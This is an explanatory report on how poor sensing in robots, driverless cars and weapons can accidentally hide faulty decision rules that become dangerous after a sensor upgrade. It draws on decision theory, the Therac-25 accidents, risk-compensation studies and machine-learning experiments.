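# Perception limits as accidental safety constraints in autonomous systems

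## Sensing, deciding and the limits that hold a machine back

Autonomous systems, such as driverless cars, delivery robots and some weapons, sense their surroundings and choose their actions without a person directing each one. Such a machine may do no harm only because its sensing is too poor to trigger a bad rule it has for choosing actions, though people tend to credit its design. If an engineer then improves the sensing, the rule takes effect and the machine becomes dangerous.

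Limits on perception may accidentally make autonomous systems safer. This possibility is relevant to recalls of driverless cars, such as Waymo's recall over stopped school buses, to accidents that followed the introduction of new radars, and to weapons that find targets faster than earlier ones did. Judging it requires some idea of where sensing ends and deciding begins.

### From sensor to action

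A small robot waiting to cross a road goes through every stage. For *Why did the Robot Cross the Road?* (2017), Radwan, Winterhalter and colleagues wrote road-crossing software for a pavement robot called Obelix and tested it on traffic data from three crossings in Freiburg, Germany.

Obelix senses its immediate surroundings with three laser scanners. It also has two car radars, one facing left and one facing right. Each radar has a narrow beam that detects vehicles up to 174 metres away and a wide beam that reaches 60 metres.

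Perception turns those signals into a description of what is present and where. On Obelix, tracking software groups the laser returns into objects and gives each a position, a size and a velocity, while the radars supply distance, angle and speed of approach.

Prediction estimates what the detected people, vehicles or objects will do next. The simplest version of the Freiburg software just assumes that every vehicle keeps its present speed, so the time to collision is distance divided by speed.

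The decision layer is the set of rules, or the learned policy, that chooses an action from this description. The simple version has one rule: crossing is unsafe if any object's time to collision drops below ten seconds during five seconds of watching the road. Obelix needs about ten seconds to cross. A car 100 metres away at 50 km/h is 7.2 seconds off, so the robot waits. At 160 metres the same car is 11.5 seconds off, and the robot may go. In the last stage, action, the motors carry out the choice.

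The researchers used this fixed rule only as a baseline for their preferred method, a random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees. They trained it on scenes that people had labelled safe or unsafe. At a zebra crossing absent from its training data, 98.6% of the forest's "safe" verdicts were correct, against 65.6% for the fixed rule. The forest recognised 82.8% of the moments that were safe. A false "safe" is far more serious than a missed opportunity because it puts the robot in front of a car. Missing a safe moment only delays the robot, unless it misses every one and never crosses.

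The random forest makes no explicit forecast of where vehicles will go, which shows that real machines do not always keep the stages separate. *Multimodal Interaction-aware Motion Prediction for Autonomous Street Crossing* (Radwan, Burgard and Valada, 2018) describes a later Freiburg system that does forecast the paths of all road users, in one stream of a neural network, while another stream reads the traffic light. The network then fuses the internal features of both streams into a learned crossing decision. In such a machine, "perception" and "decision layer" describe functions more than separate parts. An engineer can inspect the forecasts and the state of the light, but the crossing rule exists only in the trained weights, so an investigator has to infer it from the machine's behaviour.

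An upstream change is any change to sensors, perception or prediction that alters what the decision layer receives. "Better sensors" here covers all three, so it includes better software as well as better hardware. A company that makes delivery robots told ASME, the American mechanical engineers' society, that its machines reuse the software and sensor sets of its self-driving cars, with a lidar (a laser scanner that maps the full circle around the robot) and six cameras. Software can make as large a difference with the same camera. *Monocular 3D Occupancy Perception for Robots on Sidewalks via Hybrid 2D-3D Learning* (2026) presents a program that works out from a single camera which parts of the space around a robot are occupied. The program ran without retraining on a wheeled, a four-legged and a humanoid robot, with cameras at different heights. A robot could gain a three-dimensional picture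 of the pavement by downloading software.

### Three reasons for doing no harm

If a robot has never driven out in front of a car, one explanation is that its decision layer chooses well. Starship, which operates delivery robots, describes a rule for crossing: "If in doubt, the robot will not cross."

A policy limit is a deliberate restriction that law, orders, a designer or an operator places on the machine. Starship's *Robots and road users* (2022) explains that the company maps its delivery areas in advance and lets its robots cross only at agreed points. Those routes are part of the robots' operating domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and tasks in which a system is allowed to work. By design, a robot that stays within its operating domain never meets a six-lane road that its software would handle badly.

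The remaining explanation is that the robot cannot perceive the occasion on which it would do wrong. Nobody intended that.

All three look the same to an onlooker. According to Starship's *Do I need to stop at zebra crossings for a robot?*, the robot will probably stay put even when a driver stops for it, because it still detects the car. Someone watching cannot tell whether a designer wanted that much caution or whether the software cannot recognise a driver who is giving way. Radwan and colleagues explain one scene from Freiburg, in which a car slowed down throughout the five seconds and the human labeller judged it safe to cross, but the random forest's output was to wait. They attribute this to a shortage of similar scenes in the training data.

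In a hypothetical case, the robot's software contains a faulty rule that permits crossing as soon as the nearest driver gives way, because the rule's author forgot about the second lane. The rule never fires while the prediction system cannot identify a driver who is giving way. When the company installs a prediction model that can, the robot sets off in front of the stopped car and into the path of another car overtaking it. The new model correctly identified that the driver had given way, and nobody had changed the decision layer.

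The forgotten lane is a masked fault, a fault that has no visible effect because another limitation keeps the machine from reaching it. The weak prediction is an accidental constraint, a limitation that prevents harm although nobody designed it or relied on it as a safeguard.

Computer scientists have older terms for much of this. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls a fault dormant until an input of the right pattern activates it and it produces an error. The paper also notes that a system may contain "unintentional redundancy", which can stop an error from becoming a failure just as deliberate redundancy would. This resembles an accidental constraint but acts later, because redundancy catches an error that has already occurred, while poor perception keeps out the input that would have caused one. (The paper reserves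 "masking" for the systematic use of error compensation in fault tolerance, so this report uses the word more loosely.) Modifying a system, which includes making an upstream change, can also start the paper's chain from fault to failure.

Poor perception can hold a machine back only when what the machine misses would have triggered the harmful action. A robot stays on the kerb if it overlooks a driver who gives way, but it goes into the road if it overlooks a car. In the Freiburg tests, a car came round a bend from beyond sensor range and appeared only in the last second of the window. The random forest treated it as a false detection and classed the scene as safe.

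### What a clean record leaves open

Starship reports that its robots cross more than 140,000 roads safely every day. This is good evidence that the current robots rarely have accidents on their current routes, but it doesn't show why. Good rules, well-chosen crossing points and perception limits that happen to prevent dangerous actions would all produce the same figure. Distinguishing between these explanations requires an intervention, such as a perfect-perception test, which gives the decision layer the true state of the scene so that any remaining failures can be attributed to that layer.

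A robot's record of safe operation is harder to use as evidence once the robot changes. Let *x* be the probability that the robot fails on any one crossing. If crossings are independent, the probability of *n* crossings in a row without failure is (1 − *x*)ⁿ. This is tiny for large *n* unless *x* is very small, so a long record without failure is evidence that *x* is small, provided *x* stays the same. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) reports that, for this reason, IEC 61508, a general standard on the safety of electronic control systems, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. The paper calls this too strict because a small change may ruin reliability but rarely does, so the old record still has some value as evidence.

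*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) examines how much an old version A's safe record can support confidence in a new version B. In the analysis, φ is the assessor's confidence that B is at least as safe as A, however safe A really is. The paper derives a guaranteed level of confidence that B meets its safety target, using the least favourable assumptions consistent with the assessor's beliefs. Before B has made any trips, this guaranteed confidence approaches φ as A's clean record grows without limit. If φ is 95%, even a billion faultless trips by A cannot raise it above 95%. Any further confidence has to come from B's own trips or from a better reason to trust the change.

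One good reason would be that B is A plus an independent monitor that can stop the vehicle. Barring mistakes, A would then also have failed in every situation where B fails. A perception upgrade doesn't guarantee this, because B may handle many situations that A couldn't and still fail in some that A survived only because it stayed on the kerb.

Developers write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, ties this argument to "a given application in a given environment". International regulation requires a safety argument before an automated vehicle can obtain type approval, according to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025). When a perception limit accidentally constrains a machine, the safety argument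 relies on that limit as an unstated assumption. The test results are genuine, but they hold only while the machine's perception stays as poor as it was during the tests.

### Three questions for every case

Stories about upgrades that went wrong are easy to tell and easy to stretch. Three questions keep them honest:

1. Did something upstream change?
2. Was the faulty rule already there?
3. Did the harmful behaviour appear only afterwards?

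A case is a full fit if the evidence supports answering yes to all three questions. It is a partial fit if the evidence shows some of the mechanism, such as a new sensor and an old faulty rule, but one answer is no or unknown. It is not a fit if the harm happened another way, most often because the machine failed to perceive something it should have.

A case that fails one question is weaker evidence because it allows a more ordinary explanation. If nothing upstream changed, something else triggered the rule, perhaps heavier traffic or a move to a new town. The case still shows that faults can lie dormant, but not that poor sensing was keeping this one dormant. If the rule arrived with the update, the fault is a new bug, not a dormant one. This is hard to rule out when a company revises perception and decision software in the same release, and harder still with a merged network, where retraining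 may alter both at once. If the harmful behaviour had occurred before the change, the old limitation was not preventing it. At most, the limitation made the behaviour rarer, and the upgrade changed only how often the machine reaches the rule.

Even if the answer to all three questions is yes, that shows only that the behaviour followed the change in perception. Something else may have caused it, such as the operator widening the operating domain in the same month. The most convincing evidence would be that the behaviour disappears when the old perception system is restored on a test track or in simulation.

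### The case for simply seeing better

Many engineers would regard these accidental constraints as a curiosity. In their view, most harm comes from machines that sense too little, so better sensing usually improves safety.

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has been investigating Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect that glare or airborne matter was impairing its view, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Nothing in that description suggests that seeing more had made the system dangerous. The inquiry covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. It was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

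Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues likewise describe design errors that make an extra safety channel reduce safety as "quite rare". This observation applies only partly to sensor upgrades, because a safety channel can do little except stop the machine, while a better sensor may give the machine new occasions to move.

Data on human drivers partly support both sides. *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), from IIHS, an American research body funded by insurers, sorted the driver errors in more than 5,000 police-reported crashes into nearly the same stages as Obelix's. Errors of sensing and perceiving alone accounted for 23% of the crashes, and incapacity, such as drink or sleep, for another 10%. A fleet with flawless sensors that never tired might therefore avoid about a third of crashes, a large benefit. Errors of planning and deciding, such as speeding,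 contributed to about 40%, and perfect sensing would not correct those errors. The study could not count crashes that better perception would cause, because it covered only drivers with ordinary human perception.

A mathematical model of hazards at road junctions suggests how both views can be right. In some runs, *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) assumed that the driving policy failed one time in 1,000 when perception had failed, and one time in 100,000 or one in a million after correct and timely detection. Failed perception therefore made a wrong decision 100 to 1,000 times more likely. But perception seldom failed in the model, so far more wrong decisions followed correct detection than failed perception. These rates were assumed rather than measured, and different assumptions would change the comparison.

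Poor sensing acts as an accidental safety constraint when it keeps a particular faulty rule from being used. This can be true even if better sensing would not increase the total amount of harm. Such constraints are more likely in a machine that does nothing until it recognises its cue, whether a gap in traffic or a target. Obelix can stand at the kerb until the road is clear, whereas a car that stopped in the same way would endanger the traffic around it, as Radwan and colleagues point out. Such a constraint is unlikely in a car already moving at speed through fog, because the car keeps moving when it fails to see something.

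## When better information makes a fixed rule more dangerous

A machine could become less safe if its sensors improve while its rules stay the same. The statistician David Blackwell proved in papers of 1951 and 1953 that better information never lowers the average payoff of a decision-maker who makes the best use of it. His theorem doesn't cover this case, because a machine with unchanged rules may not make the best use of the better information.

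### Blackwell's theorem

By Blackwell's definition, one sensor is more informative than another if adding noise to the first sensor's readings, without knowing the true state of the scene, could produce readings just like the second's. For example, a sharp photograph is more informative than a blurred copy because you can blur a photograph but can't fully undo the blur.

In symbols, let *z* be the true state of the scene, *y* the sensor's signal, *a* the action and ℓ(*a*, *z*) the resulting loss, which is payoff with the sign reversed. A decision-maker who responds optimally picks, after each signal, the action with the lowest expected loss. With sensor *S*, the average loss is then

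B(*S*) = E_y [ min_a E( ℓ(*a*, *z*) | *y* ) ].

Sensor 1 is more informative than sensor 0 if there is a noise process G, the same for every *z*, such that

p₀(*y*₀ | *z*) = Σ G(*y*₀ | *y*₁) p₁(*y*₁ | *z*),

where the sum runs over all values of *y*₁. For a finite set of states and bounded losses, the theorem says that this condition holds exactly when B(*S*₁) ≤ B(*S*₀) for every prior belief and every loss function.

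One direction of the proof is easy. Someone with the better sensor could always add the noise and then act as before, so the best use of that sensor cannot be worse than the best use of the old one.

Many real upgrades fall outside this ranking. A thermal camera that replaces a daylight camera may detect more pedestrians at night but lose the colour of the traffic lights, and adding noise to either camera's readings cannot reproduce the other's. Adding a sensor while keeping the old ones always counts as an upgrade under this ranking, because observing two signals is more informative than observing one of them alone (*Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, 2022).

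### When the rule stays the same

The guarantee depends on choosing the action afresh for every belief the new sensor can produce. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, work out what is left of it when a fixed rule chooses instead. They have in mind scientists whose data go to a regulator or to a frozen image classifier, but the mathematics suits any decision layer that nobody updates. They split the expected loss into two parts:

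R = B + C.

B is the loss that even an optimal user of the data would incur. C, the "incompatibility cost", is the extra loss from using the fixed rule instead. A more informative sensor lowers B or leaves it unchanged, but it can raise C.

Suppose a weapon encounters 100 vehicles, 40 of them military targets and 60 civilian (all numbers here are hypothetical). Hitting a civilian vehicle counts as a loss of 9 and letting a target escape as a loss of 1, so the weapon should fire only when the probability that a vehicle is a target exceeds 90%. Its designer set the threshold at 50%. At first the weapon cannot tell the vehicles apart, so it assigns each one a 40% probability of being a target and never fires. All 40 targets escape, for a total loss of 40.

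An engineer then fits a sensor that raises an alarm for 30 of the 40 targets and 20 of the 60 civilian vehicles. After an alarm, the chance of a target is 30 in 50, or 60%, and the weapon fires. It hits 20 civilian vehicles, which adds 180 to the loss, and ten targets escape, which adds 10, for a total of 190. An optimal decision-maker with the same sensor would still hold fire and lose 40. B is unchanged, while C has risen from 0 to 150. The firing threshold was always too low, but this had no effect before the sensor was fitted because the chance of a target was only 40%, which was not enough to make the weapon fire.

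Iqbal and Rainforth also give the exact condition for avoiding this. Write *b* for the probabilities that correct reasoning assigns to the possible states after a signal, and *f*(*b*) for the action the rule then takes. The rule's expected loss at that belief is

r(*b*) = Σ *b*(*z*) ℓ(*f*(*b*), *z*).

More information never hurts under the rule, whichever two ranked sensors are compared, if and only if r is concave, meaning that its graph never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points. A better sensor spreads beliefs out, which replaces one point on the graph with an average of points on either side, and concavity ensures that this average is no higher than the original point. In the weapon example, r is not concave, because r per vehicle rises gradually to 0.5 as the chance of a target approaches 50% and then jumps to 4.5. An optimal rule always gives a concave r, so more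 information never hurts under it, as Blackwell's theorem states.

In this example, the harm came from improving the sensor only partially. A perfect sensor would have reduced the loss to zero, because the bad part of the weapon's rule applies only under uncertainty.

### When the machine wants something else

Updating the rule doesn't help if it serves the wrong goal. Suppose a weapon chooses optimally after every signal, but its designers gave it credit for every military vehicle destroyed and forgot that military ambulances are protected. By Blackwell's theorem, better sensors can't lower the weapon's expected score, but the theorem doesn't cover the loss that people care about. A perfect sensor may cause the greatest loss because it finds every ambulance.

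Better information can also appear to help an agent with distorted beliefs when it does not. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) finds that information can have positive value for an agent who does not follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, "but only from her perspective". Judged by the correct probabilities, the gain may disappear. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) similarly finds that when updating is not Bayesian, less noise generally does not guarantee more value, except under rules that are effectively equivalent to Bayes' rule. An engineer who judges an overconfident machine by its own confidence scores could therefore record an improvement while the machine's real results got worse.

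### When the threshold belongs to the old sensor

Many decision layers compare a raw score with a fixed threshold instead of calculating a probability. Someone chose that threshold by trying it out on the sensor in use at the time.

Suppose a weapon's old camera gives targets an average score of 60 and buses an average of 30, with both sets of scores normally distributed and a standard deviation of 10 points. The weapon fires at anything that scores above 50, which includes about 84% of targets and 2% of buses. A new camera produces sharper images and higher scores, averaging 120 for targets and 70 for buses, with the same standard deviation. The two groups are now further apart, so the new camera is more informative in Blackwell's sense. But if the threshold stays at 50, the weapon fires at about 98% of buses. Raising the threshold to 95 would cut that to 0.6%, and the weapon would still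 fire at more than 99% of targets.

The concavity condition doesn't apply here because it covers only rules whose action depends on the probabilities. A score of 70 used to mean "almost certainly a target" and now means "probably a bus", yet the action is the same. The shift could just as easily have gone the other way and made the weapon fire too rarely. The rule is easy to fix if someone remembers that the meaning of the score depended on the camera.

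Learned decision layers can come to depend on particular kinds of input in the same way. Iqbal and Rainforth trained pairs of classifiers on handwritten digits. The only difference within each pair was that one classifier had mostly seen sharp measurements of the top of the digit, and the other of the bottom. A sensing policy trained for one classifier gave worse results with the other. The gap narrowed as the measurement budget grew and every policy could measure most of the image well, so the experiment shows a mismatch between policy and classifier, not harm from extra information.

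### What happens when the machine recognises nothing

Whether a fixed decision layer does more harm after an upgrade depends heavily on what it does with things it fails to recognise. Let *N* be the number of encounters, *q* the share in which the machine recognises what is in front of it, *w* the rate of harm after recognition and *m* the rate of harm without it. Then

harm = *N* [ *q w* + (1 − *q*) *m* ].

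If *w* and *m* stay fixed, raising *q* increases harm when *w* is greater than *m* and reduces it when *w* is smaller.

A weapon that recognises nothing usually doesn't fire, so *m* is close to zero and the failure to recognise objects protects bystanders. Suppose a weapon encounters 1,000 protected objects, such as ambulances, and its decision layer wrongly engages 5% of those it recognises. If it recognises 10% of them, it makes 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 5 wrongful engagements. If an upgrade raises recognition to 90%, it makes 45, because the same error rate now applies to nine times as many objects. Designers would have to cut that error rate from 5% to about 0.6% to get back to 5 wrongful engagements.

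These numbers are also invented, and they leave out the best argument for better sensors. A weapon with a poor camera may mistake an ambulance for an armoured truck and fire on it, in which case *m* is not zero. If it wrongly fired at 5% of the ambulances it failed to recognise, the upgrade would make no difference, and above 5% it would save lives. An upgrade that also gave the decision layer better grounds for sparing ambulances would lower *w*. So even for weapons, whether an upgrade saves lives is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how often the old weapon fired by mistake at things it had not properly recognised.

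A car that recognises nothing keeps moving, so *m* is large. Because *w* is small, better perception reduces crashes on the same roads. Suppose a fleet has 100,000 encounters with people, vehicles and obstacles. The old perception system misses 1% of them and the new one misses 0.1%. A miss ends in a crash 10% of the time, and the decision layer still causes a crash after 0.02% of correct detections. The last column of the table shows the case where the company responds to the better results by using the cars five times as much.

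| | Old perception | New perception | New perception, five times the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 100,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Crashes after a miss | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Crashes after detection | about 20 | about 20 | about 100 |
| All crashes | about 120 | about 30 | about 150 |
| Decision layer's share | about 17% | about 67% | about 67% |

The upgrade removes three-quarters of the crashes, though even perfect detection would leave 20. It also makes the decision layer the main cause of crashes instead of a minor one, even though that layer's error rate has not changed. A rising share of "decision" crashes in a company's records is therefore not a sign that the decisions have got worse.

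Expansion can cancel the whole gain. In this example, a fourfold increase in use brings the total back to 120, and a fivefold increase brings it to 150, including 100 from a decision layer that used to cause 20. Whether that is a bad outcome depends on what the extra trips replace. If people would otherwise have driven those trips themselves and crashed more often, the larger fleet saves lives overall. If the cars move into places where nobody drove before, or take trips from trains, the extra crashes are a real loss.

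Limited perception in cars protects people mainly indirectly, by keeping speeds low and operating domains small. The first United Nations rules for automated lane keeping capped the system at 60 km/h and confined it to roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. When GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, considered a proposal to allow 130 km/h, it discussed how far ahead the car can detect things and how it should slow down if something impairs that range. The braking distance at 130 km/h is about 4.7 times as long as at 60. Safety distances for robots near people rest on similar reasoning.

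A speed cap chosen to suit the sensors is a deliberate policy limit, but it can also hide faults that nobody considered when setting it. For example, a planner that handles merging traffic badly at 110 km/h causes no trouble under a 60 km/h cap. Better sensors are a good reason to lift the cap, even though they don't fix the planner.

### Do people spend the gain?

The fivefold expansion is an assumption, but economists have argued for half a century about whether people respond to safer equipment by taking more risk, which they call risk compensation or offsetting behaviour. In the best-known study, from 1975, the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman examined the first American car-safety regulations, including compulsory seat-belt fitting. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes his boldest finding, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". In *Sam Peltzman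 Thinks You Should Belt Up*, by Peltzman and Strong, he explains that the rules appeared to have made accidents more frequent but milder, leaving the number of driver deaths unchanged. He also calls the study "a primitive piece of work" that he would send back to an undergraduate today. He maintains that his critics accept that people offset some of the benefit and dispute only how much.

Several later tests found much less offsetting than Peltzman did. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, detected some, but the engineering benefits appeared to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, concluded that belts reduce deaths, though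 by less than NHTSA had estimated, and found no significant evidence of offsetting.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated Cohen and Einav's analysis and extended it to 2019. If wearing a belt made drivers take more risks, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should rise. Laws that let police stop a driver merely for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9% fewer deaths among people in vehicles, and most versions of the analysis detected no rise in deaths outside them. When the researchers weighted states by population, however, three of four versions linked a switch to this stricter kind of law with more deaths among non-occupants. By contrast, *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, a study of airbags and antilock brakes, reports that most earlier tests had found some offsetting, although they relied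 on aggregate data that can't follow individual drivers. This evidence makes partial compensation plausible, but not the complete compensation in Peltzman's original result.

Seat belts are an imperfect comparison because they protect drivers in a crash without improving their view of the road. A few studies have tested systems that do improve it. Stanton and Pinto (2000), in *Behavioural Compensation by Drivers of a Simulator when using a Vision Enhancement System*, put eleven students in a driving simulator with an infrared display. The students drove faster at night and in fog with the display than without it, and slowed down again after the researchers made it fail. But every student drove the unaided runs first, so practice may account for part of the increase. Hollnagel and Källhammer, in *Effects of a Night Vision Enhancement System (NVES) on Driving*, expected the 40 experienced drivers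 they tested to speed up as well, but the drivers didn't do so significantly. They noticed obstacles such as moose from 400 to 500 metres away and used the extra time to brake and swerve with more control.

Road data are mixed too. Texas McCombs' *Driving Assistance Systems Could Backfire* describes an analysis of 195,743 vehicles in which blind-spot detection was associated with 9.34% fewer speeding events, while lane-departure and forward-collision warnings were associated with 5.34% more. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* reports such an association for three systems in Israeli police records, but this correlation could also arise if people who drive more, or faster, are more likely to have the equipment.

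Changes in who drives may matter more than changes in how they drive. Bjørnskau and Fosser (1996) compared a stretch of Norwegian road before and after it got street lights, with an unlit section as a control. Drivers went slightly faster and paid less attention. More women and elderly people also seemed to be driving in the dark. For those who had stayed at home after nightfall, the old darkness had kept their exposure to night-time accidents at zero. (Earlier research had nonetheless found that lighting reduces accidents in the dark.)

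None of these responses comes near the fourfold increase needed to cancel the gain in the car example. In driverless fleets, though, the company decides whether to take more risk, not the driver. A new lidar doesn't by itself make the software drive less cautiously, but managers can decide to open another city, allow night service or raise the top speed, which can multiply exposure far more than any single motorist can. Those decisions leave a record that a regulator can ask to see before the expansion begins.

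### The fault behind the interlock

The best documented precedent for a dangerous fault hidden by another part of the system is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled hospital machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. Built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, it gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*).

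The Therac-25's predecessor, the Therac-20, had a computer mainly for convenience. Its hardware could work alone and kept its own protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which physically prevent the beam from starting in an unsafe state. AECL designed the Therac-25 around software from the outset and decided not to duplicate all of those safeguards. It also reused Therac-20 routines, apparently without its quality assurance manager knowing. AECL's March 1983 safety analysis excluded residual software errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them.

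In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then moved the cursor up and corrected it. The software had already accepted the prescription as complete. One part of the program registered the correction and another did not, so the machine was set partly for X-rays and partly for electrons. The prescription was for 180 rads, but later simulations indicated a dose of between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in under a second. The patient died five months later. The same sequence occurred at the hospital in April, and a second patient died afterwards.

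The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator worked out that the fault appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly. The clinic had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first serious accident, and the operator had become faster with practice. Slow typing may also have been an accidental constraint, and a closer parallel to poor sensing than the interlocks were, because it determined what input reached the software and when.

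News of the Tyler accidents led Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, to examine his centre's Therac-20. Its fuses and breakers had been tripping since it arrived, sometimes three times a week when a new class of students started practising on it. Borger traced the trips to certain editing sequences and found the same bug that had caused those accidents. Leveson and Turner explain that the bug was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because independent circuits prevented the beam from turning on.

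The Therac machines only partly fit the three questions. The faulty software was already in the Therac-20, and the injuries occurred only with the Therac-25, which lacked the interlocks. But sensing had not improved. AECL had left out a safeguard downstream of the software, one that was deliberate but had concealed this particular bug by accident. The Therac-25 was also a new design, so the comparison is less clean than if AECL had removed the interlocks from a Therac-20.

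The interlocks left blown fuses each time they worked, though nobody understood what the fuses meant until the Tyler accidents. When poor perception keeps a system safe, it usually leaves no such evidence, because no error occurs for a log to record.

The type of fault may also differ. Leveson and Turner consider coding errors like this one fairly unusual in computer-related accidents, most of which involve errors in the requirements, such as omissions and mishandled environmental conditions. A crossing rule whose author forgot the second lane is such an omission. Checking the code against its specification would not reveal it, because the specification has the same gap.

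AECL recalled the Therac-25 in 1987 and added hardware safeguards against software errors. Three decades later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls those too.

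## Experiments that improve or perfect what the machine sees

Users of the Therac-25 discovered its fault through accidents, but researchers can look for such faults deliberately. Some improve one component of a system and then measure the whole system's performance again. Others give a machine the true positions of the objects around it and count the failures that remain. Nearly all of this work concerns driving software, where engineers call the decision layer the planner.

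### A better depth estimate and a worse detector

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, asked whether improving one machine-learning model can make a larger system worse. They treat the system as a network in which upstream models supply inputs to downstream ones. A "self-defeating improvement" occurs when engineers replace an upstream model with one that has a lower test loss, and a downstream model's test loss then rises even after they retrain it on the new inputs. This differs from the trouble caused by a threshold left over from an old camera, because the engineers have updated the downstream model.

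To explain how this can happen, Wu and colleagues split the downstream model's excess loss into three parts. Let *w* be the downstream model that the engineers end up with and *w*\* the best possible one. Let *w*† be the best model that has to work from the upstream model's output, and *w*ₕ the best of those that belong to the type the engineers chose to train, such as linear models. If L is the expected loss, then

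L(*w*) − L(*w*\*) = [L(*w*†) − L(*w*\*)] + [L(*w*ₕ) − L(*w*†)] + [L(*w*) − L(*w*ₕ)].

The first bracket is the upstream error, the loss that no downstream model can avoid because the upstream output lacks necessary information. This error can grow when the upstream model is scored on the wrong thing. For example, a model that separates cats from dogs may score better by making all dogs look alike in its output, but a downstream model then can't identify breeds from that output.

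The second bracket is the approximation error, which grows when the best use of the new output is too complicated for the chosen type of model. In one illustration, the downstream model can draw only straight lines, and more accurate upstream positions form a pattern that a straight line can no longer separate.

The third bracket is the estimation error, which comes from limited training data and imperfect training. A downstream model trained on six examples may learn a simple boundary but miss the more complicated one that better inputs require.

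If the new output is more informative in Blackwell's sense, the first bracket can't grow, but the other two can. Many improvements don't meet that condition, because the average error may fall while errors grow in the cases that matter downstream. Wu and colleagues also describe two upstream models with opposite errors. The downstream model used the pattern of disagreement between them to classify everything correctly, and correcting one upstream model destroyed that pattern.

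They then tested a detection system like one a self-driving car might use. A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions, and an upstream model estimates the disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the pictures. Depth equals a constant divided by disparity. A fixed routine converts the depths into a cloud of points, and downstream models search the cloud and the images for cars and pedestrians.

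The old upstream model was trained to minimise errors in depth, and the new one to minimise errors in disparity. The researchers judged both by average disparity error, which fell from 1.28 with the old model to 1.21 with the new one. They trained two designs of detector on each model's output and tested them on KITTI, a standard collection of road scenes. The table shows average precision for three-dimensional boxes, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

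| Detector and object | Old depth model | New depth model | True depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN, cars | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Frustum PointNet, cars | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Point-RCNN, pedestrians | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Frustum PointNet, pedestrians | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Three of the four scores fell, and the fourth hardly changed. However, the detector with that fourth score dropped from 50.49 to 48.29 when the researchers evaluated its boxes as seen from above.

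Performance on the two kinds of object fell for different reasons. A small disparity error on a distant object becomes a large depth error, so the old model had learned to limit its errors on distant objects. The new model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond, where most of the cars were, so the upstream error on most cars seems to have risen.

The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 metres, where the new depth model was better, so the upstream error probably fell. The fault lay in the pedestrian detectors' training data, which also included more distant people, whose outlines were now noisier. When the researchers removed those people from the training data, the new depth model improved both detectors, and Point-RCNN's score rose from 30.53 to 34.20 instead of falling.

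True depth gave by far the best score in every row. As in the invented weapon example, the partial improvement did harm even though a perfect one would have helped. The experiment shows that an upgrade can disrupt the way components depend on each other. It doesn't show unsafe decisions, because its downstream models are detectors and nothing in the system chooses an action.

### When an extra input makes a driver worse

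De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine showed in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) that a planner can get worse when engineers give it more to observe. They studied behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to reproduce an expert's action from what was in view at the time.

They illustrate the problem with two imaginary copies of a driving network. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, because this predicts the driver's behaviour almost perfectly in the training recordings. On the road it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after someone has braked. The second network can't use the light, so it learns to brake for the pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well.

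De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. Networks with this extra input needed many more demonstrations to match networks without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the network with the previous action predicted unseen expert moves more accurately but scored fewer points when it played.

They also reproduce driving results from an earlier study by Wang and colleagues, set in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The study compared a network that saw the car's recent path with one that didn't. The network with the path predicted the expert's driving better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when the networks drove, it averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the other network, and covered about half the distance. The collision counts varied widely between runs, so the direction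 of the difference is more reliable than its size.

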